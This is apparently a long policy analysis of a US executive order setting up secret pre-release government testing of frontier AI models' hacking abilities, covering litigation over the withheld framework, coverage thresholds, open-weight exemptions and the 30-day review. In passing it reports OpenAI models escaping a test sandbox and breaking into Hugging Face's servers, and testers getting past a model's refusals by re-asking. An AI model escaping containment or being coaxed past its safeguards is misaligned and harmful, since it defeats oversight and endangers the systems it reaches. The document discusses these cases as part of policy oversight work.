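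The argument for hurry had three parts. The 2015 information-sharing law was due to expire on September 30, and Congress was debating its renewal without knowing how Gold Eagle used it. New models were passing through the review every few weeks under rules that outsiders could not check. Investors, independent testers, and California legislators voting on AI standards, among others, were making decisions that depended on those rules. Several of them filed statements in support. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) is by the head of Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds AI software for lawyers. He was not neutral, since Legion had filed its own suit against the government in June.

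The first records, 132 pages from OSTP, arrived by mid-September. The office had blacked out nearly all of them. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the discussions. Kratsios' involvement was expected because the agencies had to consult him.

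The two sides then reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms given to AI companies for joining Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records of legal authority. It dropped its direct request for the names of participating developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the refusal that followed as coming "despite" the agreement. But agreeing to narrow a request does not normally stop an agency from claiming exemptions, so the refusal did not necessarily break the agreement.

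The refusal came on October 30 in a letter from ONCD on behalf of all four defendants. They had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and were withholding every page. They also said that no part could reasonably be separated and released. With the letter came a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 court decision, *Vaughn v. Rosen*. This is a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it, so that the requester has something to argue against and a judge has something to check. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what it contains:

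| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no document described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. Either the agencies gave companies no such terms in writing or the search missed them. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions among the documents it reviewed.

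### What the exemptions cover

Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information. ONCD wrote that releasing the records without authorization "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government cited the 2015 information-sharing law, which protects data on cyber threats that companies give to federal agencies. That law does not clearly cover the framework, which is a set of procedures that officials wrote. The government's argument would be stronger if the text repeated something a company had submitted under the law.

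Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The government claimed it only for the messages about trusted partners, which it says derive from confidential customer lists.

Exemption 5 protects the government's privileged internal communications. ONCD's letter invoked three privileges under it: communications with the president and his close advisers, legal advice, and deliberations before a decision. The privilege for deliberations normally covers drafts and recommendations but not the policy an agency finally adopts, so it matters legally whether the July 31 text was finished. If the framework was "complete by the deadline", as the White House said, it is hard to call it deliberation. Describing it as an evolving document helps the government more. The presidential privilege could cover even a finished text. Hammond had anticipated a dispute about that privilege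 in August, when he told Mitchell that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege" and that final decisions of this kind were "textbook public records". He may have been too confident about ONCD, which is part of the president's executive office, but a privilege for advice to the president does not obviously cover a document written for companies to follow.

### Classified or not

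The claim under Exemption 1 is the hardest to reconcile with what officials said earlier. That exemption covers only classified material, and in August a White House official had answered a question about the framework by talking about things that "are unclassified". Protect Democracy's complaint says the group is not seeking classified material, so a valid classification of the whole text would undercut its request for the framework.

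A few explanations could reconcile the two positions. The official may have been speaking loosely, since the remark was about unclassified things in general and did not mention the framework. The government may have classified the document later. Federal classification rules allow this even after someone has requested a record, provided the government has not officially made the record public and a senior official takes responsibility for each document. Or the framework may repeat some of the classified material from section 3(a), such as the threshold for coverage.

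The last explanation is the most natural one, but it would justify blacking out some passages rather than all seven pages. The way officials handled the text also suggests that it was not secret from the start. They sent a draft to companies, which returned it with changes, and later presented the final version to staff from at least six firms. Officials normally cannot show classified documents to people without security clearances. Some AI company employees have clearances, and the ban on photographs shows that officials were being careful, but people do not usually exchange marked-up drafts of material whose release would gravely damage the country.

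Protect Democracy could still lose. Courts tend to defer to the executive on classification, and a remark by an unnamed official in a news story is weak evidence against a formal statement by the government. A judge could also order the release of parts of the framework and leave the rest classified. That would be a good outcome for most of the critics, who have mainly asked how the process works.

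### The case for secrecy

The White House declined to give Axios an explanation and did not respond to Semafor. Mitchell reports two defences, national security and the document's changing nature, and the October letter adds a third, the protection of companies' confidential information.

The security argument has some force. Details about where the government keeps an unreleased model, who can access it and which partners already have it could help an attacker steal it. But officials could leave those details out of a public version, and the order already keeps the tests and the threshold secret.

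The commercial argument is strongest for the list of trusted partners, because a rival could learn about a developer's business from its choice of early customers and use that information. Release dates are also sensitive, but a general procedure doesn't have to include them.

Officials understandably wanted to keep revising the text, because the government had never run such a scheme and models were changing fast. Publication might make each revision look like a reversal and give companies grounds to complain when officials departed from the text. Still, agencies often publish guidance and amend it later, and a company planning a release would probably prefer a published rule that changes to one it has seen once and couldn't copy.

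### The case for publication

On September 9 the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations from across the political spectrum wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories included the liberal Center for American Progress, the conservative Americans for Prosperity, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the free-market R Street Institute. These groups disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so their joint request is more significant than another letter from AI safety advocates would have been.

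The signatories accept in their letter that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. They ask for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, arguing that the government is gaining first access to a powerful technology and, with it, the power to deny access to everyone else. They also wanted Congress to have the text while it worked on AI legislation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, similarly told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

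Most of the disagreement is about whether officials can separate the procedure from the secrets. The government's position in October was that they could not reasonably do so. Outsiders can't test that without seeing the text, but if officials could explain the process to a meeting of competing companies, they could probably explain at least some of it to the public.

Semafor reported that firms outside the briefing might not opt in because they did not know enough about the scheme. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". According to Nolan, smaller and open-source labs worry that customers will come to prefer models that look government-approved. The coalition letter makes a similar point and warns of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies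 could shape the rules in their own favour.

These complaints are reasonable, but publishing the framework would only partly resolve them because the threshold would stay secret. A small developer could read all seven pages and still not know whether its next model was covered. It would learn whom to call, what protections it could expect for its model, and perhaps how to nominate a trusted partner. Axios' sources thought the framework would not cover many companies with less advanced systems. Not knowing the procedure would matter little to those companies, although they could still lose customers.

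Outside researchers face the same limit. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks, or see who is helping to shape the framework. Publishing the framework could show who is helping to shape it, but the order deliberately keeps the benchmarks secret.

Protect Democracy supports the researchers' case in its complaint with a recent example. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. Others could learn from both, but they could not tell whether the government's review tested for the same failure or whether their new safeguards conflicted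 with federal requirements. Axios' sources said in September that the final framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. An outside reader might have spotted that omission in August, when there was more time to fix it.

Publishing the criteria, whatever they are, would also make favouritism easier to spot. In its request, Protect Democracy cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies gave to his political causes. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The group offers no evidence that donations or grudges have affected a review under the framework. But because the criteria and the participants are both secret, outsiders cannot tell an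 honest process from a corrupt one, which is also a problem for officials who have done nothing wrong.

### How the known features are known

Almost everything reported about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people, some of whom heard about the August meetings second-hand. The table separates those reports from official documents.

| Feature | How it is known |
|---|---|
| Government access for up to 30 days, with rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property | The order requires the framework to cover these; the actual terms are unpublished |
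| Title, date and length | The government's index, as described by Bot Mutiny |
| Completion by August 1 | White House officials speaking to Axios and CBS News; the date in the index fits |
| Coverage of closed models only, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | Unnamed sources for Axios; Nolan's and Mitchell's sources support parts of this |
| Secure storage, access logs and limits on employees' use during the review | Unnamed sources for Axios |
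| Review by officials from several parts of the administration | Unnamed sources for Axios |
| Preference for models close to release | People familiar with the discussions, speaking to Axios |
| No process for public incident reporting | Unnamed sources for Axios, in September |
| Government messages to labs about trusted partners | The government's index |

Most of the reported contents first appeared in one article, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Later accounts often repeat it, and Protect Democracy cites it for the handling rules in its memorandum to the court, so the memorandum is not independent confirmation of those rules. The details are plausible and nobody has publicly denied them, but they describe a text that people saw briefly in early August and that officials may have changed since.

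## How a model comes to be covered, and why open-weight models are left out

The only official account of how a model becomes a "covered frontier model" is a few lines in section 3 of the order. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies. Officials test the model's hacking ability with a secret method and compare the result with a secret threshold. The NSA's director then decides after consulting other officials. The unpublished framework presumably fills in the details, but in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

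### From a developer's question to the NSA's answer

The developer takes the first step. Under section 3(b)(i) of the Federal Register text, the framework must let developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether models "under development" are covered. Axios described the finished framework in much the same terms. Nobody has said publicly how soon a developer would get an answer. Officials reportedly prefer to see models close to release, but a company that waits until then to ask may delay its launch. If it asks earlier, the model may change after the government answers.

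The order promises protections for covered frontier models, but officials can't easily know that a model is covered until they have tested it. The developer therefore has to hand something over before those protections clearly apply, which could be the model itself, limited access to it, or the developer's own test results. The framework may well extend the protections to this stage. It is also unclear whether the first tests use up any of the 30-day access window. On the order's wording they don't, because the window is for models already labeled as covered.

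It is also unclear which of the three agencies behind the benchmarking runs the tests, or how much of the result a developer sees. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes an article by Merve Hickok, who presumed that participating companies would learn how their own models scored, but added that developers without a security clearance might not. In that case, the engineers who built a model could know that it was covered but not why.

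The order is unclear about who decides whether a model is covered. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director straight after a phrase about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and nobody in particular is responsible for applying it. The order is usually read as giving the director both jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, warns that no outsider could then catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final say. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, but they work under contract for the Department of War, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

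Nothing in section 3(a) requires a developer to submit a model before the director can designate it. Officials could test a model that is already on sale, or one with downloadable weights, without asking anyone, but they would need the developer's help to test an unreleased closed model. The order attaches no duty to designation, so designating a model that no one had submitted would not start a 30-day review. The developer would still have to volunteer access.

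The order provides no appeal and no procedure for retesting a model after an update or for lifting a designation once the model's abilities have become common. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that wanted to sue would need grounds in some other law. The developer would also not have seen the full result, which would make it hard to show what was wrong with it.

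### How testers measure hacking ability

Published evaluations give a fair idea of what a secret one might involve. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one of the fuller accounts, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI uses two kinds of test.

One is a set of 70 separate tasks, in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption, and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, and 19 suit a practitioner. The other eight normally take an expert with ten or more years in the field. AISI gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how long it can work on a problem.

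The other kind is a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model must break into from start to finish. The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and counted the steps it completed.

AISI put two Chinese open-weight models through both and compared them with older closed models:

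| Open-weight model | On the 70 tasks | On "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier | Kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, then stalled; got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, a lesser Anthropic model released seven months earlier |

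V4-Pro appears to be a few months behind the best models on the short tasks but much weaker on the range, so an official's assessment of it would depend heavily on which test they used. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has few ranges and can't easily tell whether a stalled model lacks the skill for the next step or is just bad at sticking to a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good score doesn't mean that the model could break into a well-guarded company. However, AISI thinks the open-weight models' results are probably slightly low because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

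Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone "materially understates the risk", because an attacker will give it tools and a harness, the software that lets it act on its own. Booz Allen is a government contractor with an interest in making the cyber threat look large, but the point about tools seems right, and test conditions can have a large effect on results.

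### A hypothetical threshold

As an invented example, suppose the NSA covered any model that could complete hacking tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Decoder reported on a Lyptus Research study that estimated models' "time horizons", meaning the length of task they can handle, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5.3 Codex had an estimated time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, so it would fall well short of the threshold in the first test and clear it in the second.

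The study also found that time horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours takes about ten months. A tester's choice of token budget can therefore matter as much as a new generation of models.

The number of attempts and access to tools have similar effects. In a second invented example, a model meets the threshold if it solves half of a set of equally hard tasks. Its chance of solving a task on any one attempt is 10% without security tools and 20% with them. If attempts are independent and a task counts as solved when any attempt works, the model's expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *n* is the number of attempts.

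| Hypothetical test conditions | Expected score | Covered at 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, 1 attempt | 10% | No |
| No tools, 5 attempts | 41% | No |
| No tools, 10 attempts | 65% | Yes |
| Tools, 1 attempt | 20% | No |
| Tools, 5 attempts | 67% | Yes |

If the testers averaged the attempts instead, the model with tools would score 20% no matter how many attempts it got. Real tasks also vary in difficulty. A model that always solved the easiest fifth and never solved the rest would gain nothing from trying again.

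Attackers can make more than five attempts, which is a reason for testers to be generous. Cost won't limit attackers much either. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run on a range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repetition may not help a model that keeps stalling at the same step. But a more generous test also puts more models above the threshold, which gives the NSA more models to examine.

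All this makes a bare verdict of "covered" hard to interpret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says business customers will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing or how one model compares with another. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the secret tests but adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. That seems workable even if the screen is crude, because a harmless model that met its criteria would only go on to the secret tests.

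### The definition reported in August

Under the order, whether a model is covered depends on its measured hacking ability. According to Axios, the framework that companies saw on August 4 instead defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms.

The order covers any model that scores above the threshold, regardless of whether people can download it or a better model exists. Under the reported definition, both of those factors affect whether a model is covered. "National security risks" could also include risks other than hacking, such as help with biological weapons, though the order sets up no benchmark for that.

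The two versions may be consistent. The phrases could be a plain-language summary of the secret threshold, or officials could apply both tests and measure only models that are closed and among the best. The wording is also second-hand, so relying on it would be unwise.

If "state-of-the-art" is accurate, though, the standard is relative and rises whenever a better model comes out. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark," because a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the best of its day.

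AISI's range results show how far the two kinds of standard can diverge. If officials had set a fixed threshold in November 2025 at the level of Opus 4.5, which was then a leading model, it would have covered Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.2, which got as far as Opus 4.5, would have been covered in June if open-weight models counted. As more models passed the threshold, officials would soon be reviewing some whose capabilities were already familiar.

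Under a relative standard, Opus 4.5 would have been covered in November but GLM-5.2 would not have been in June, because Mythos had raised the threshold in between. This keeps the list of covered models short, but an ability that worried officials in the autumn no longer triggers review by the summer, even if many of the computers it threatens still have the same flaws. A relative standard also means that some model is always covered, even in a year when no new model is especially dangerous.

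A fixed threshold tracks the danger more closely, while a relative one is easier for a small staff to manage and focuses on models that may find flaws nobody has found before. Officials could get some of both benefits by starting with a fixed threshold and raising it as defences improve. The order allows for this by instructing them to "maintain" the benchmarking.

### The open-weight exclusion

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model and modify it. Axios reported that the framework excludes such models and explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, the morning after the White House meeting. The order itself refers to AI models in general and makes no exception for open ones.

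The exemption may not have been meant to last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Ten days later, PYMNTS wrote in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* that the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing.

By early December the administration had apparently not announced any such change. The government's list of withheld records runs to September 17, but the only version of the framework on it is the July 31 text. If officials had finished a revised version by September 17, their search should probably have found it. They could have revised the text later, or started testing open-weight models without revising it.

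Officials have not publicly explained the exemption. Nvidia, which took part in the August briefing, is a leading American developer of open-weight models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the briefing, according to Axios and Mitchell. Huang advocates open models and had the chance to argue for an exemption, but neither Axios nor Mitchell reported what he asked for.

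### The case for leaving open models out

The best argument for the exemption is that the framework has no leverage over Chinese developers, who make the leading open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which come from Moonshot and Alibaba. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

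If the framework had covered open-weight models, only American developers would have taken part, accepting a delay of up to 30 days while their Chinese competitors released models without one. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models after the recent fuss about Chinese ones.

Open models are also useful in ways that closed ones aren't. AISI notes that people can run them on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt them to a particular job, and count on them staying available and unchanged. Some safety research is possible only with access to the weights.

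These are good reasons to treat open models gently, but they may not justify a complete exemption. The review is supposed to be voluntary, so an American developer for which the delay would be too harmful could decline. And if the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, the exemption currently spares American developers very little. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, which hardly makes Ergo state of the art. The exemption would matter much more under a fixed threshold, or if an American open model caught up.

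Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption for open-weight models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Closed American models now face a review that Chinese open models don't, but reviewing American open models too would not remove the Chinese companies' advantage, and might add to it.

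According to Axios, officials had considered several other ways to deal with Chinese models, including making American companies liable for breaches if they host such models, restricting trade, and issuing an official advisory against using them. These measures might change which models a bank buys, but they would not stop a hacker who already has a copy of one from using it.

### What the exclusion costs

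The main argument against the exemption is that nobody can recall released weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options by releasing the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much, because people with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers got past V4-Pro's refusals without undoing its training, by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

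A review before release is the last chance to keep an open-weight model's dangerous abilities out of circulation, whereas a closed model leaves some room to correct a mistake afterwards. The framework reportedly covers closed models but not open-weight ones, which is backwards if the aim is to catch irreversible errors.

How much this matters depends partly on how long open models take to catch up. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the gap for the research group Epoch AI in October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capability, scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Other estimates are in the same region:

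| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Time horizon on hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

These studies use different tests, so the higher figure in October doesn't show that the gap grew after July. The gap was between six and ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, and AISI's like-for-like comparison found that it had since narrowed. Open models seem to lag less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months in general ability as of May.

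Epoch's estimate implies that a closed model may go through a 30-day review and a limited release to trusted partners, and about half a year later anyone can download an open-weight model that hacks roughly as well. That second model may be released without any US official having seen it. Restricting access to the closed model then no longer keeps the ability away from attackers. The repairs defenders made in the meantime still help, so AISI describes the gap as time to prepare.

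The six-month gap between closed and open models is long enough to fix a lot of software, so Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went too far when it argued in June that progress in open models had already settled whether to restrict closed ones. The gap could also change. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

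Open-weight models already have serious cyber capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, each needing a single click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 per release.

The same month brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began calling it "Black October". Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, saw it as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he also took the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now trying to patch the internet. The disclosures are weak evidence against open models in particular, because closed models find flaws too.

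The exemption is only partly to blame for this. Z.ai is a Chinese company and probably would not have shown GLM-5.3 to the NSA even if invited. The problem is mostly that the framework is voluntary and American, while the strongest open models are Chinese. Ending the exemption would bring in American developers such as Nvidia and Amazon, which might matter a great deal if one of them took the lead.

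An extension could also have the NSA test open-weight models without the developer's consent. Once a model's weights are public, the NSA can download them and run its classified benchmark the same day, wherever the model comes from. CISA could then tell hospitals and utilities what kinds of attack to expect. The order would already allow this, and the NSA may be doing it without public knowledge, since the benchmarking is secret.

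## What happens in the 30 days, and who gets a model early

Once the NSA's director has designated a model, section 3(b)(ii) of the order lets the developer give the government access to it "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner. The developer and officials together choose which companies and agencies get access next, and the order sets no date for release to everyone else.

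### Two readings of the clock

In the order's text, the testing comes before release to other trusted partners. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes it that way, but many accounts place the testing before public release. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, wrote for the Associated Press that the government could vet models for up to 30 days before "their public release". An alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), also says officials would assess models "prior to public release". Scientific American's phrase, before releasing the models "more widely", fits either version.

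The looser version could mislead anyone planning around a release date, though it isn't exactly wrong, since officials who test a model before partners get it also test it before the public does. Suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on January 4, 2027, officials use all 30 days, and the developer wants partners to have the model for two weeks before the public does.

| Event | Window ends when partners get the model (the order's text) | Window ends at public release (many reports) |
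|---|---|---|
| Government gets access | January 4 | January 4 |
| Partners get access | February 3 | January 20 |
| Public release | February 17 | February 3 |

The order's text puts the review and the partner stage one after the other, so the public waits for the combined length of both. The other reading lets them overlap, so the wait can be as short as the longer stage. The two readings therefore differ by at most the length of the shorter stage, which is never more than 30 days because the review lasts no longer than that. With a 30-day review and a 60-day partner stage, the public would get the model on April 4 under the text and could get it on March 5 under the other reading.

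The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last, however, so there is no deadline for public release on either reading. The stage can be short. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners on June 26, and by July 8 the government had reportedly cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

The order's version also makes the partners wait. A bank that could have started looking for flaws in its systems on January 20 can't start until February 3. If open-weight models take six or seven months to match closed ones at hacking, as Epoch AI estimated, a full 30-day review uses up about 15% of the time defenders have to prepare.

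The order's text is clear enough that its 30-day period must end when the developer releases the model to partners. The framework could still measure the period differently. The order also doesn't address developers that plan to release a model to the public without releasing it to partners first, but the framework may.

### No pass or fail

"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. Officials could finish in a week, and a developer could offer ten days and stay within the wording. The order has no provision for testing that is unfinished on the last day. The period is counted back from the developer's planned release date, so the developer controls the timing.

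Section 3 does not give officials the power to grant or refuse approval at the end of the review, or to extend it. If they find that a model can break into a power company's network, they can tell the developer and ask it to strengthen the safeguards, but the developer may release the model anyway. A White House official told CNBC in July that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The quotation appears in a copy of CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), whose other sources described a much stricter arrangement.

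A developer would probably take such a warning seriously, if only because the government has powers outside the order. The order may also give officials some leverage. Developers and officials are supposed to choose the trusted partners together, but they have no deadline for agreeing. An official who disliked the test results could delay settling the list, and the developer would have trouble telling this from ordinary caution.

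### How officials are supposed to handle the model

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or leak the model. The requirements on use presumably limit what officials may do with a model besides testing it. Those limits matter because the NSA both tests models and gathers intelligence, and a model that finds unknown security flaws is also useful for spying. The order leaves the terms to the framework.

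Unnamed sources told Axios that officials would keep the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that reviewers would come from several parts of the administration. Logs make a leak easier to trace, but involving several agencies increases the number of people who could leak.

It is unclear whose computers the model would run on. The developer could keep it on its own servers and let officials use it remotely, which would better protect the trained parameters. But officials would then be sending questions from their classified benchmark through a company's machines, which is a reason to run the model inside a government system, or at least in a facility cleared for classified work.

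The environment also has to keep the model from escaping. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July had escaped from a test environment, and the models that the NSA designates will be unusually good at this kind of hacking.

One reported rule would limit employees' access to models during the 30 days, but it is unclear whose employees it covers. Axios wrote only that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Protect Democracy cited that article in its court filing but wrote that "company employees" would face the restriction. Limiting government employees' access would be an ordinary precaution of the kind the order's insider-risk clause calls for. If the rule instead covers the developer's staff, engineers would lose some or all access to their own model for up to a month shortly before its launch, and might be unable to fix the problems that testers found.

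The first meaning seems more likely because the order's safeguards apply to the government's access, and Axios mentions the limit right before the storage and the logs. But the original sentence allows either meaning, and the framework could restrict both groups. The filing also calls the government's access "exclusive", a word the order doesn't use.

### What testers can find out in a month

Thirty days is probably enough to measure a model's hacking ability with existing tests. The longest runs in a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used 100 million tokens each. At an assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second, such a run would take about 28 hours, and testers can do ten at once. They would spend most of the month on slower work, such as getting the model running on a secure system, reading through what it did, and deciding whether a failed attack shows a lack of skill or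 a fault in the test.

Evaluators have said that short tests can miss some of what a model can do. METR, an independent group that tests frontier models, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort to produce better performance. AISI's July tests of open-weight models had the same limitation.

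The order provides for "access" without specifying which version of a model officials will get, or whether they may see its internal reasoning or retrain it. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, which show what a model can do, but testers also need the version that customers will get to find out how well the safeguards work.

A short review is better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. If testers see a model break into a simulated company, they know it can do so, at least in that simulation, but a model that fails for 30 days might have succeeded with better tools or another month of work.

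Rare failures are even harder to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses. Testers who run it 1,000 times have about a 10% chance of seeing this happen (1 − 0.9999^1,000), and they would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. A popular model can reach 10,000 uses very soon after release, so the public could easily encounter a failure that a month of careful testing missed.

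A model may also still be changing while reviewers test it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that fine-tuning and other late training steps can change what a model can do, and calls for reviewers to detect such changes. Officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready for release, which makes it more likely that they test the version people will use. But a developer that learns of a serious flaw on day 25 has five days to deal with it, unless it postpones the launch.

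Klaas Meinke's view that 30 days is enough therefore seems right for known dangers that testers already have benchmarks for. The doubts apply more to dangers nobody has thought to test for.

### Whether the month is worth the wait

A delay matters more the faster new models replace old ones. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said the cut from 90 days was probably a good change because 90 days "is more than an entire product cycle". By that estimate, even 30 days is more than a third of a cycle. In July, CNBC reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had largely caught up with the American models, and cited David Sacks's warning that if the United States slowed itself down with rules, other countries would not follow suit.

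The review may delay a release by less than its full length, because a developer with a nearly finished model still has its own tests to run and a launch to prepare. If that work would have taken three weeks anyway, a 30-day review adds nine days.

The value of those days to the country depends on how officials use them. They could use the model to find flaws in federal systems before anyone else has it, and warn the operators of critical infrastructure. The developer might learn about a weakness in its safeguards from people who know how foreign hackers work. But the order doesn't require the testers to pass on the flaws they find, to Gold Eagle or to anyone else. If the results stay in a classified report, operators such as hospitals gain little from the wait.

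If officials hold copies of the models, the review also creates a new target for thieves. Federal systems could at times contain unreleased models from several companies, along with notes on how to get past their safeguards. A stolen model would be as hard to recall as an open-weight one. Companies already run this risk on their own servers, but a second copy gives attackers another system to attack and another group of insiders to approach. Deleting the government's copy after the review would reduce the risk. The order doesn't require this, though the unpublished terms may.

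A month of checking seems a reasonable delay for a model far ahead of everything before it, as Mythos Preview was in April. The full 30 days is harder to justify for a slightly better version of a model officials already know well. The order lets officials finish sooner in such cases, and whether they do will probably determine how much developers resent the process.

### How a customer becomes a trusted partner

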